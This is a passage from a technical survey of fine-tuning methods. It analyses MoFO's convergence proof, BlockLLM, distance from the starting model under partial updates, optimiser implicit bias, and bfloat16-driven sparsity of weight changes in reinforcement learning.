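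Chen and colleagues recommend choosing $\alpha$ with a small trial. The user fine-tunes on a random sample of the training data with several values of $\alpha$ and keeps the one that best balances performance on the target task against general ability. They did this with 10% of the maths data and values from 5% to 80%. GSM8K scores varied little, while general ability was best at 15%, so they chose that value. Results on the full dataset followed the same trend. In their experience, the best value usually lies between 5% and 20%.

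This procedure requires tests of the abilities that the user wants to keep, and it can't protect abilities that nobody thought to test. It also gives MoFO a slight advantage in comparisons. Chen and colleagues chose MoFO's update fraction partly by its scores on the general benchmarks they then used to measure forgetting, but they chose LoRA's rank by its score on the target task. Comparing the methods over a range of settings is fairer.

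### What the convergence theorem covers

Greedy selection could in principle leave part of the gradient untouched for ever. Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. They assume that:

- each step uses the gradient over the whole dataset, with no batch noise;
- the loss has a minimum value and limited curvature, though it need not be convex;
- the learning rate shrinks as $\eta/\sqrt t$;
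- $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2} < 1$, which the usual settings satisfy, and $\epsilon = 0$.

Then the smallest value, over $T$ steps, of the largest gradient entry satisfies

$$\min_{0\le t<T}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\rVert_\infty = O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{\sqrt T}\right)$$

The learning rate has to shrink because Adam's steps don't necessarily get shorter as the gradient does. With a constant rate, the weights could keep jumping back and forth across a minimum. The shrinking rate also makes the gradient change ever more slowly, so momentum becomes an accurate estimate of it. The weights with the largest momentum then have nearly the largest gradients, and the proof can therefore treat MoFO as if it selected weights by gradient.

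Write $\lVert g_t\rVert_{\text{top}}$ for the sum of the absolute gradients over the top $\alpha$ of each block. The proof shows that

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1}) \le -\frac{C_1}{\sqrt t}\,\lVert g_t\rVert_{\text{top}} + \frac{C_2}{t}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on $t$. The first term is the progress from moving the selected weights, and the second covers curvature and the error from using momentum in place of the gradient. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives a total of at most $C_2(1+\log T)$ for the error terms, while the factors $1/\sqrt t$ add up to at least $S_T = 2(\sqrt{T+1}-1)$. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the starting loss and the minimum loss. The loss can't fall by more than $\Delta$ in total, so at least one step must have

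$$\lVert g_t\rVert_{\text{top}} \le R_T = \frac{\Delta + C_2(1+\log T)}{C_1 S_T}$$

The largest entry is part of this sum, so it can't exceed $R_T$ either, and this is the theorem.

A bound on the largest gradient entry is weak for a big model, because many small entries can have a large sum. If each of seven billion entries is one millionth, they add up to 7,000. When $\alpha$ is 100%, MoFO becomes ordinary Adam and $\lVert g_t\rVert_{\text{top}}$ is the sum of all the absolute entries, so the same argument bounds that sum for Adam.

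The proof also bounds the whole sum for MoFO, at the cost of a factor of $1/\alpha$. The top $\alpha$ of the entries in a block are at least as large as the average entry, so they hold at least a share $\alpha$ of the block's total. It follows that

$$\alpha\,\lVert g_t\rVert_1 \le \lVert g_t\rVert_{\text{top}}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \min_t \lVert g_t\rVert_1 \le \frac{R_T}{\alpha}$$

For example, if ten entries have sizes 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and four zeros, the top 20% account for 6 of the total of 10. If all ten entries are equal, the top 20% account for only 20% of the total, and the bound is weaker by the full factor of five. When 15% of the weights are updated, that factor is about 6.7. The real factor may be lower, because $C_2$ gets smaller when fewer weights move.

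The theorem doesn't cover the experiments, which used batches of 128 examples and a different learning-rate schedule. In *MGUP*, Chang and Yuan (2025) study a related method that takes larger steps on a fixed share of the weights and smaller steps on the rest. They prove that the AdamW version, without weight decay, converges with noisy gradients. But the smaller steps are never zero, so MGUP, unlike MoFO, doesn't hold any weights in place. Chen and colleagues prove a separate theorem about distance from the starting model for a simplified loss.

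### BlockLLM

A greedy rule can also save memory if it chooses whole layers and keeps them for many steps. In *BlockLLM*, Ramesh, Laradji and colleagues (2024) first considered selecting weights by size, which needs no gradients. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and found that training often changed weights with small values. This suggested that size was a poor way to choose weights, so they used gradients instead.

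BlockLLM gives each layer $l$ the score

$$\frac{\lVert\tilde G_l\rVert}{f_l}$$

where $\tilde G_l$ is the layer's gradient after processing by Adam and $f_l$ is the share of past steps in which the layer was active. It adds layers in order of score until they contain enough weights for the chosen update fraction. Since the last layer usually takes the total over the target, a mask then keeps only the entries with the largest processed gradients.

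Dividing by $f_l$ favors layers that have been active less often. A layer with a norm of 6 that has been active 60% of the time scores 10, while a layer with a norm of 2 that has been active 10% of the time scores 20 and is selected first. In a pre-training test on a model with 60 million weights, leaving out this factor raised the loss early in training, when gradients are noisiest.

BlockLLM keeps the chosen layers active for at least $m$ steps, where $m$ is called the patience. After that, it selects again as soon as the loss on the current batch is no lower than the recent average. While the loss is falling quickly, the same layers can stay active for longer. Once the loss levels off, about half of all batches will have a loss above that average, so a new selection follows soon after the first $m$ steps.

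BlockLLM stores moments only for the active layers and resets them when the selection changes. Ramesh and colleagues tried moving the moments to main memory and bringing them back later, but this did not improve performance. To avoid storing every gradient, BlockLLM computes gradients for only a few inactive layers at each step and records their norms, so some norms will be out of date when it next selects layers.

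The score is also less informative for inactive layers, which have no stored moments. If Adam computes an update from only one of their gradients, every entry is near 1 or −1 unless the gradient is very small, so the norm mostly reflects how many weights the layer has.

Ramesh and colleagues used BlockLLM to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca instruction data, with an update fraction of 5% and a patience of 100 steps. BlockLLM reached a lower loss than BAdam, LoRA and GaLore (a method that saves memory by compressing gradients) on both training and held-out data. It also used the least memory and took about as long as BAdam. All four methods used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which probably hurt LoRA's results, because LoRA's best learning rate in Thinking Machines' experiments was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

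Full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B would not fit on the 80-gigabyte GPU used in the experiments, so the BlockLLM paper compares its method with full fine-tuning on the much smaller RoBERTa. Both methods averaged 86.6 over eight language-understanding tasks, but BlockLLM used 7.2 gigabytes of memory and full fine-tuning used 8.3. None of these experiments measured forgetting.

To test BlockLLM's selection rule, Ramesh and colleagues reversed it on Llama-2-7B so that it favoured the layers with the smallest norms. The loss fell more slowly and ended much higher. This shows that the choice of layers matters, but outperforming the reversed rule is easier than outperforming random selection, which they did not test under otherwise identical settings.

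The DistilBERT experiments also bear on the stability explanation for MoFO. Each run updated the largest 2% of weights and chose a new set every 1,000, 4,000 or 6,000 steps. Runs that chose less often updated fewer weights in total (36%, 14% and 10%), but accuracy was almost the same (82.45%, 82.45% and 82.07%). On this small task, concentrating updates on fewer weights did not help, although choosing weights by size may work differently from choosing them by momentum, as MoFO does.

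## Whether partial updates end nearer the starting model

Chen and colleagues expected MoFO's partial updates to leave the fine-tuned model closer to the starting model. Whether they do depends on how hundreds of steps add up and where training stops. Distance here is $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2$, the square root of the summed squared changes in the weights.

### From one step to many

If $k$ weights each move by $\eta$, the step has length $\eta\sqrt{k}$. Adam's first step moves almost all $d$ weights by the learning rate $\eta$, so its length is about $\eta\sqrt{d}$. If a mask freezes 85% of the weights, the step is still about $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, of the full length.

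After the first step, Adam's updates differ in size across weights, and a filter that selects for large momentum tends to keep the larger updates. If the momentum values are normally distributed and all weights have the same second moment, the largest 15% of updates account for 56% of the full step's squared length, so the masked step is 75% as long as the full one. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on MoFO's step length that grows roughly with the square root of the update fraction. But the bound includes a constant of about 318 at Adam's usual settings, so it is far too loose to show how much shorter the steps are in practice.

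Shorter steps may also lower the loss less, so training may need more of them. Suppose all weights have equal, constant gradients and one full sign step of length 1 would lower the loss far enough. A mask that updates a quarter of the weights gives a step of length ½ that lowers the loss by a quarter as much, so training needs four steps. If each step updates a different quarter, the steps are at right angles and the model ends $\sqrt{4}\times\tfrac12 = 1$ from its start, the same distance as after the full step. If every step updates the same quarter, the steps all point the same way and the model ends at distance 2.

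Partial updates compare more favourably with full fine-tuning when both run for the same number of steps. With steady gradients, a random 15% mask updates each weight 15% as often, so the model ends 15% as far from the starting model as it would with full fine-tuning. With pure noise, updates partly cancel under both methods, and the model ends 39% as far away. But the partial method may also have learned less by then, and full fine-tuning can stay closer too if it stops earlier or uses a lower learning rate.

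With 32 equal blocks, each BAdam step is about 18% as long as a step that updates every weight, but BAdam updates every block over a full cycle. If it ends nearer the starting model after training on the same data, that may only be because each weight has had fewer updates.

### A loss that one weight can satisfy

To show that MoFO can reach a closer solution, Chen and colleagues use a loss with two weights:

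$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (\theta_1-1)^2(\theta_2-1)^2$$

The starting model is at (0, 0), where both slopes are −2. Adam moves both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), 1.41 from the start. MoFO moves only one weight per step and breaks the tie by moving $\theta_1$. Once $\theta_1$ reaches 0.1, its slope is −1.8 and the slope for $\theta_2$ is −1.62, so MoFO moves $\theta_1$ again. It continues to (1, 0), 1 from the start.

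Their theorem extends this to any number of weights, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^d (a_i\theta_i-b_i)^2, \qquad a_i, b_i > 0$$

This loss is zero as soon as any one weight reaches its target, $c_i = b_i/a_i$. Until then, the slope for weight $i$ is $2\mathcal{L}(\theta)/(\theta_i-c_i)$, which is steepest for the weight closest to its target. MoFO therefore starts with the weight that has the smallest target. Each move brings that weight closer and makes its slope steeper relative to the others, so MoFO never switches to another weight. It ends at a distance from the starting model equal to the smallest target. Adam also stops when one weight reaches its target, but by then it has moved all the others, so it ends farther away. The proof assumes that Adam converges and that the learning rates are low enough that neither method overshoots.

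The loss is unusual because changing any single weight far enough solves the whole task. The nearest solution therefore always requires changing only one weight, which suits a method that changes one weight at a time. Other losses give different results:

- With $(\theta_1-1)^2+(\theta_2-1)^2$, the only solution is (1, 1), so every method that converges to a solution ends there.
- With $(\theta_1+\theta_2-1)^2$, Adam and gradient descent reach (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.71, while greedy selection of one weight ends at (1, 0), a distance of 1.

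Even on the product loss, much of MoFO's advantage comes from comparing it with Adam. Suppose the two targets are 1 and 2. A sign step moves both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the start. Gradient descent with very small steps also moves both weights but ends at about (1, 0.27), which is 1.04 from the start and only slightly farther than MoFO's 1.

Partial updates don't guarantee the solution closest to the starting model on this loss either. Chen and colleagues also tried random selection and half fine-tuning, and both ended farther from the start than MoFO. Random selection keeps switching between the two weights, so it moves both before either reaches its target.

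### Fitting one equation

The second loss in the list is a small case of a more general problem. For small changes, a network's output depends roughly linearly on its weights. To raise one output by 1, training must find a change $\delta$ that satisfies

$$a\cdot\delta = 1$$

where $a_i$ is the output's sensitivity to weight $i$. With the loss $\tfrac12(a\cdot\delta-1)^2$ and a start at $\delta=0$, the gradient is always a multiple of $a$. Three methods then end at three different solutions.

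Gradient descent moves along $a$ and ends at $a/\lVert a\rVert_2^2$. Greedy selection of a single weight always chooses the one with the largest $|a_i|$ and moves it by $1/|a_i|$. A sign step, a simplified form of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount $s$. The output then changes by $s\lVert a\rVert_1$, where $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so $s$ must be $1/\lVert a\rVert_1$.

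| Method | Distance from the start | One entry of 10 and 10,000 of 0.01 | 100 entries of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $1/\lVert a\rVert_2$ | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| Single weight | $1/\max_i\lvert a_i\rvert$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sign step | $\sqrt d/\lVert a\rVert_1$ | 0.91 | 0.1 |

In the uneven case, the sign step moves each of the 10,000 weak weights as far as the strong one, about 0.009, and the weak weights together produce 91% of the change in the output. Moving only the strong weight gives a solution nine times closer to the starting model than the sign step does. In the even case, moving a single weight gives a solution ten times farther from the starting model than the other two methods do.

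Between these extremes, suppose a method takes sign steps on a fixed share $p$ of the weights, choosing those with the largest sensitivities. It ends closer than a full sign step if

$$\frac{\lVert a_{\text{top}}\rVert_1}{\lVert a\rVert_1} > \sqrt p$$

where $a_{\text{top}}$ contains the chosen entries. For an update fraction of 15%, the chosen weights must hold more than 39% of the total absolute sensitivity. If the entries of $a$ follow a bell curve, the top 15% hold only about 35%, and the masked method ends 9% farther away. If large entries are more common, as in a Laplace distribution, the top 15% hold about 43%, and it ends 11% closer.

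A fixed random mask that updates 15% of the weights ends about 2.6 times as far from the starting model as the full sign step, because those weights hold only about 15% of the total. A random mask redrawn at every step updates every weight about equally often, so over many small steps it approaches the full sign-step solution and ends no nearer the starting model.

Whether partial updates end closer to the starting model therefore depends on which optimiser they replace and how uneven the gradient is. On this problem, no method can end closer than gradient descent, which goes straight to the nearest solution. A partial method can end much closer than Adam if a few weights have most of the effect on the output, but it can also end farther away.

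The example also limits an argument for half fine-tuning, which Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HFT*, apply by freezing a random half of the weights in each round of training and changing the selection between rounds. They treat freezing as a penalty on distance from the old weights:

$$\lambda\lVert (I-M)(\theta-\theta_0)\rVert^2$$

Here $M$ selects the weights that may change, so the penalty covers only the frozen half, and the other half can move farther to compensate. With 100 entries of 1, gradient descent on only 50 of the weights ends 0.141 from the starting model, 41% farther than the 0.1 it reaches when all the weights can move.

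### The implicit bias of optimisers

When many solutions fit the data equally well, an optimiser may consistently reach one kind without any explicit penalty, a tendency called its implicit bias. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies this in linear models with more weights than examples. If gradient descent fits the data exactly, it ends at the exact solution closest to the start in Euclidean distance. This is because every gradient is a combination of the data vectors, so gradient descent never moves in directions that don't affect predictions on the training examples. The same holds for gradients from single examples or small batches. So in these models, a partial method that fits the data exactly can't end closer to the start than gradient descent does.

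In the one-equation example, moving only the most sensitive weight minimises the sum of absolute changes, and the sign step minimises the largest change to any weight. For the uneven $a$, that largest change is 0.009 with the sign step and about 0.1 with either of the other methods, so the sign step stays closest to the starting model by this measure.

The result for a single weight does not always hold when there are several equations. Gunasekar and colleagues explain that greedy coordinate descent can end at a solution whose sum of absolute changes is larger than necessary. They also give an example with two equations and three weights in which steepest descent under another measure of distance does not reach the solution that is closest by that measure, even with extremely small steps. The one-equation formulas for coordinate and sign descent are therefore less general than the result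 for gradient descent.

For one equation, the sign step accurately models where Adam ends. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that Adam started from zero converges to a solution in which every weight has changed by the same magnitude, whenever such a solution exists. A single equation always has such a solution. The weights' gradients differ only in scale and sign, and Adam's division cancels the scale. Momentum doesn't alter this, but the proof leaves out $\epsilon$.

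Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, extend the analysis of sign descent to a matrix $W$ that must satisfy $Wx=y$ for one input $x$. Sign descent from zero, with step sizes that shrink slowly enough, converges to

$$W = \frac{y\,\operatorname{sign}(x)^\top}{\lVert x\rVert_1}$$

No other solution has a smaller largest entry. In a numerical test on a small regression problem, Adam also converged to the solution with the smallest largest entry. Without momentum and with exact calculations, Muon instead converges to $yx^\top/\lVert x\rVert_2^2$, the same solution as gradient descent. So an optimiser can update every weight in the matrix and still reach the solution closest to the starting point in Euclidean distance.

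Other work on Adam studies classification, where the weights keep growing as the loss approaches zero, so researchers look at their final direction. Setting both of Adam's averaging constants to zero gives sign descent, as *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) notes. For linear classifiers, *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam without $\epsilon$ favours solutions that separate the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of their largest weight. Gradient descent instead favours a wide margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights. In experiments on two-layer networks that distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, *Flavors of Margin* (2024) finds that Adam at its default settings behaves much like sign descent just after the network classifies all the training examples correctly.

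But *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam can lose this bias when it trains on small batches, while sign descent with enough momentum keeps it. The learning-rate schedule also matters. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights. They prove that when these networks have more than two layers and train at a constant learning rate, no standard measure of size, such as Euclidean length, explains which solutions Adam reaches. Adam's second moments settle into a pattern that depends on the path of training, so the final direction depends on the starting weights.

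These results concern very long training, while fine-tuning often lasts a few hundred steps. Based on them, the sign step is useful for understanding Adam's early updates and simple problems, but unreliable for predicting a fine-tuned language model's final weights.

### Distances measured in language models

Chen and colleagues measured how far MoFO moves real models. They divide the change in each weight matrix or vector by its starting size and average the results:

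$$D(\theta,\theta_0)=\frac1B\sum_{k=1}^B\frac{\lVert\theta^{(k)}-\theta_0^{(k)}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_0^{(k)}\rVert}$$

where $B$ is the number of blocks. This differs from the distance in the theory, because a vector with a few thousand weights counts as much as a matrix with millions.

On Pythia-160M, MoFO ended about 20% as far from the starting model as Adam did, and both reached a low fine-tuning loss. This is good evidence that MoFO found a closer solution. But shorter steps could explain much of the difference. In the experiment that compared selection rules on the same model, MoFO updated 3% of the weights at a time. At that fraction, if both methods moved every weight they updated by the same amount, each MoFO step would be 17% as long as Adam's.

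Step length may also explain why Lion ended so much farther from its starting point than Adam did on this model. Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the full learning rate. When gradients are mostly noise, this makes its steps more than four times as long as Adam's at the same learning rate.

Chen and colleagues also compared distances after training Llama-2-7B on maths problems. MoFO, with an update fraction of 15%, ended closer to the starting model than full fine-tuning, half fine-tuning, LoRA and two methods that penalise weight changes. The comparison with the penalty methods favours MoFO, because it used the penalty strengths that gave the best maths scores, and stronger penalties would normally keep the weights closer. Full fine-tuning also learned slightly more than MoFO, which may explain part of its greater distance.

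*Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (Xu and Zhang, 2024), an independent study, found that training fewer weights left the solution farther from the starting model. Xu and Zhang fine-tuned open OPT models on small language tasks. They drew a random mask once, applied it to two kinds of attention matrices, and kept it throughout training. They varied the share of trainable weights from 10% down to 0.001%.

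The sparser masks also needed much higher learning rates. With only 0.001% of the weights trainable, the best rate was as high as 0.1. In similar tests on images, full fine-tuning worked best at $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$, while training 0.01% of the weights worked best at 0.1. Xu and Zhang explain both results by the curvature of the loss, which they found to be lower under sparser masks. Lower curvature allows larger steps without diverging, and the few trainable weights need such steps to fit the data.

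The one-equation example shows the same connection. Its largest curvature is $\lVert a\rVert_2^2$, and gradient descent moves a distance of $1/\lVert a\rVert_2$. If the weights are equally sensitive and a random mask leaves a share $p$ of them trainable, the curvature falls to $p$ times its former value and the distance grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt p$, which is tenfold when one weight in a hundred is trainable.

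These findings don't contradict the MoFO measurements, because MoFO selects weights by momentum and can select different ones at each step. Xu and Zhang used fixed random masks and searched for the best learning rate at each level of sparsity. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate for MoFO and full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, so MoFO both updated a different selection of weights and took shorter steps. A more direct test would lower the learning rate of full fine-tuning, train both methods to the same target score, and compare their distances from the starting model.

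## Sparse weight changes that appear without a mask

Full fine-tuning can leave most weights at their starting values even though nothing freezes them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models from before and after reinforcement learning and found that it had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights. Their comparison covered ten models and seven algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, which score answers the model writes during training, and DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. In the models they checked, supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%.

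The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix. The average rank of the changes was more than 99% of the maximum. This is the reverse of LoRA, whose update has a low rank but may change every entry.

Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause of the sparsity is training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. When they used SFT to train a model on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO only lowered the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%.

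### Training the subnetwork alone

To test whether the unchanged weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues ran full fine-tuning and recorded which weights had changed by the end. They then restarted from the same model with the same data and settings, but set the gradients of the weights that had not changed to zero. They ran this test with DPO and PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards the intermediate steps of an answer.

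The restricted runs scored slightly higher than the full ones. The restricted DPO model averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 for full fine-tuning, and the restricted PRIME model scored 72.2 on maths, compared with 69.8. With a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights matched between the restricted and full DPO models, and 90.5% matched between the two PRIME models. With a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched in both pairs.

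Much of this agreement is automatic, because the mask froze exactly the weights that ended the full run at their starting values. If it froze 80% of the model's weights, the figures imply that about 70% of the trained weights matched under DPO and about half under PRIME. Agreement at the looser tolerance is also weak evidence, because at the learning rate used in these runs, $5\times10^{-7}$, Adam takes about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight by 0.0001.

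The mask comes from a finished run, so it saves nothing the first time. Reusing it in another run would miss many of the weights that run changes. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

### How bfloat16 rounds small steps away

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, traced the sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model training. When they repeated the training in float32, a more precise format, the models performed identically but their weight changes were no longer sparse.

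Bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger weights. A weight of 0.002 lies between $2^{-9}$ and $2^{-8}$, where the gap is

$$\frac{2^{-9}}{128} = 2^{-16} \approx 0.000015$$

The nearest available value is about 0.001999. A step of 0.00002 moves the weight past the halfway point to the next value, so the stored weight changes. A step of 0.000001 covers a fifteenth of the gap, so the weight rounds back to its old value.

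Adam moves most weights by up to about the learning rate, so that rate largely determines whether a step changes the stored weight. Chen and colleagues used 0.00002 for SFT on Llama-2-7B, while reinforcement learning often uses about 0.000001. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) estimate that at a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical Adam step changes only weights smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude. In the five models they examined, 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than that. At each step, about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same even though about 99% of the gradients were non-zero.

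The measured share of changed weights also depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights below about 0.002 in magnitude, neighbouring bfloat16 values are closer together than that, so this rule misses real changes. In one model trained with PPO, 19% of the weights changed under this rule, compared with 48% at a tolerance of 0.00000001. Across the 12 models they checked at the stricter tolerance, the share ranged from 12% to 50%.

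In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test designed to match bfloat16 exactly and found that reinforcement learning had changed 8% to 64% of the weights, while SFT had changed 81% to 99%. By this measure, reinforcement learning still changes fewer weights than SFT, but often far more than 30%.

### What a float32 master copy changes

If training stores the weights only in bfloat16, a step too small to change the rounded weight has no effect, even if it is repeated a million times. Mixed-precision training avoids this because Adam updates a float32 master copy, and the model runs on a copy rounded to bfloat16. In the example, steps of 0.000001 in the same direction add up in the master copy, and after about eight of them the rounded weight changes.

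*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the bfloat16 and float32 copies of the weights during reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each step, 99.3% to 99.4% of the bfloat16 weights were unchanged, but only 0.54% of the float32 weights were unchanged. Adam was updating nearly every weight, and the sparsity appeared only after rounding to bfloat16.

Whether a weight looks unchanged after training depends on how its steps add up. A weight of 0.01 has to move about 0.00003 before its rounded value changes. Over 400 Adam steps with a learning rate of 0.000001, it moves 0.0004 if its gradient always points the same way, which is more than enough. If its gradients are pure noise, most of the movement cancels and it typically moves only 0.00002. About 87% of such weights would then round back to their starting values. At ten times the learning rate, only about 12% would.

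A low learning rate and noisy gradients can therefore produce this kind of sparsity even if no weights are special. Zhu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. They still argue that rounding only amplifies the sparsity, because the optimiser works in float32 and small steps in a consistent direction would eventually add up to a visible change. In their view, reinforcement learning must also favour certain parts of the model.

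### Which directions reinforcement learning avoids

Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs to see whether they tended to change the same weights. The runs started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. When two runs were compared within one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along the rows or columns of the matrices.

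Zhu and colleagues also compared the principal directions of each matrix, which Subspace Tuning protects. SFT rotated these directions substantially and altered their strengths, while reinforcement learning barely changed either. They suggest that reinforcement learning keeps each change in the model's outputs small, and that the structure of the pretrained model then steers the weight changes away from its principal directions. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning makes smaller changes to the weights, which rotate a matrix's directions less. Comparing weight changes of equal size would distinguish between the two explanations.

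Rounding could also account for much of the evidence from individual weights. Principal weights are the entries that are large in a low-rank approximation of a weight matrix. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of them than chance would predict, and more of the weights with small values. Principal weights tend to be large, and bfloat16 rounding makes large weights harder to change. Runs from the same starting model also share small weights, so their changes should overlap.

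The paper's causal test has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues rotated some matrices in a way that didn't affect the model's outputs. In the rotated layers, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to chance level, which they take as strong evidence that the model's geometry guides the changes. But rotation also changes which entries are small, so rounding should produce a similar drop. Repeating the test with float32 weights throughout would show how much of the effect remains.

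Training with masks supports their account more directly, though it also has the rounding problem. Training only the most principal half of the weights slowed learning the most. Training about 70% of the weights, chosen because they were non-principal or small, closely followed full fine-tuning. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that trains principal directions, did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

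### SGD and AdamW in reinforcement learning

If Adam's equalised steps make so many weights change, plain gradient descent should change fewer. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B on maths problems using GRPO with each of four optimisers. Scores are averages over six benchmarks, with answers limited to 8,000 tokens.

| Optimiser | Momentum | Step scaled for each weight | Average score | Weights unchanged |
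|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | yes | 69.5 | 91.30% |
| RMSProp | no | yes | 71.1 | 86.47% |
| SGD with momentum | yes | no | 67.3 | 99.99% |
| SGD | no | no | 70.0 | 99.99% |

Models trained with SGD scored about the same as those trained with AdamW, though SGD changed only about 0.01% of the weights. SGD also used less memory because it stores neither of Adam's moments. But the paper's score table leaves out the starting model, so it doesn't show how much either optimiser improved the model.

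Results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B were less favourable to SGD, which was competitive with AdamW but not consistently as good. With answers of the same length, SGD averaged 56.8 and AdamW 58.2, a gap no larger than the effect of three questions on the 30-question AIME 2024 test. SGD was 0.6 and 1.5 points behind after a longer run on automatically generated puzzles, and six points behind on one of the maths tests after training with PPO. But it led by 2.6 points when maths answers were limited to 3,000 tokens, and by more than eight points on coding.

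The table shows that scaling the step for each weight, not momentum, makes the changes dense. Take two weights of 0.002 whose gradients differ by a factor of 20. If SGD moves one by 0.00002, it moves the other by 0.000001, and only the first step is large enough to change the stored weight after rounding. Adam's first step moves both by the learning rate, so both stored weights change at a learning rate of 0.00001 and neither changes at 0.000001. With SGD, rounding acts somewhat like greedy selection because it keeps the steps that are large relative to the weight. Adam removes most of the differences in gradient size that this selection depends on.

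Mukherjee and colleagues give two reasons why reinforcement learning may need Adam less than SFT does. First, the square root of Adam's second moment varied about 22 times less between weights in reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence because smaller gradients also shrink that spread, and Adam cancels the overall size of the gradients, so the relevant measure is the spread relative to the average value. Second, momentum barely matched the current gradient in reinforcement learning, with a cosine similarity of −0.007, compared with 0.997 in SFT. This fits the idea that successive steps in reinforcement learning largely cancel.

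More than 0.01% of the weights may have received useful updates with SGD. The count uses the same tolerance of 0.00001, so it leaves out smaller changes, many of which the float32 master copy can hold. The number of weights that cross a rounding threshold also depends on the learning rate, and SGD needed a much higher one than AdamW.

### Conservative SFT on robot models

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, looked for a similar difference in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They trained one such model, π0, on a single simulated task and then tested it on tasks it could already do. Their comparison included PPO with and without clipping, a trust-region constraint that limits how far an update can usefully change the probability of an action.

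| Training | Success on new task | Average success on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25% | 49% |
| SFT | 90% | 9% |
| PPO without clipping | 87% | 3% |
| PPO with clipping | 95% | 39% |

PPO with clipping changed 15% of the weights, while SFT changed 30%. A weight counts as changed if it moved by at least 0.1% of its starting value, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the language-model figures. The method that changed fewer weights also retained earlier skills better, but clipping also limits changes in the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show that sparsity protected those skills.

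Conservative SFT tries to get a similar benefit without reinforcement learning. It multiplies the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on each example by

$$\omega = e^{-\mathcal{L}/\tau}$$

and treats $\omega$ as a constant when computing the gradient. An example whose loss equals $\tau$ gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. Training therefore starts mostly with examples the model already handles fairly well. Raising $\tau$ over time brings the method back towards ordinary SFT.

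On π0, conservative SFT and ordinary SFT both reached 90% success on the new task, but conservative SFT averaged 34% on the earlier tasks, compared with 9% for ordinary SFT. On another model, GR00T, conservative SFT did better on the earlier tasks (59% compared with 49%) but worse on the new one (63% compared with 70%). Weight changes spread more slowly under conservative SFT than under ordinary SFT, but ended less sparse than under clipped PPO.

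Zhang and colleagues argue that the method helps because shrinking a gradient by a factor of $\omega$ reduces the expected damage to earlier skills by a factor of $\omega^2$. That holds for a plain gradient step, but they trained with Adam, which largely cancels a constant change in gradient size. Under Adam, the benefit must therefore come mainly from changing which examples dominate each batch and how their influence changes during training.

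## Which measure of drift predicts forgetting

Clipped PPO changed fewer of the robot model's weights than SFT did and preserved more of the model's earlier skills. But the number of changed weights is only one measure of drift. Others are based on how far the weights moved, which directions they moved in, or how much the model's outputs changed. A training method can keep one of these measures low while another is high.

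Let $\delta = \theta-\theta_0$ be the change in all the weights and $\Delta W$ the change in one matrix. For a prompt $x$, the starting model gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ and the fine-tuned model gives it $\pi(y\mid x)$.

| Measure | Formula | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weight distance | $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ | none |
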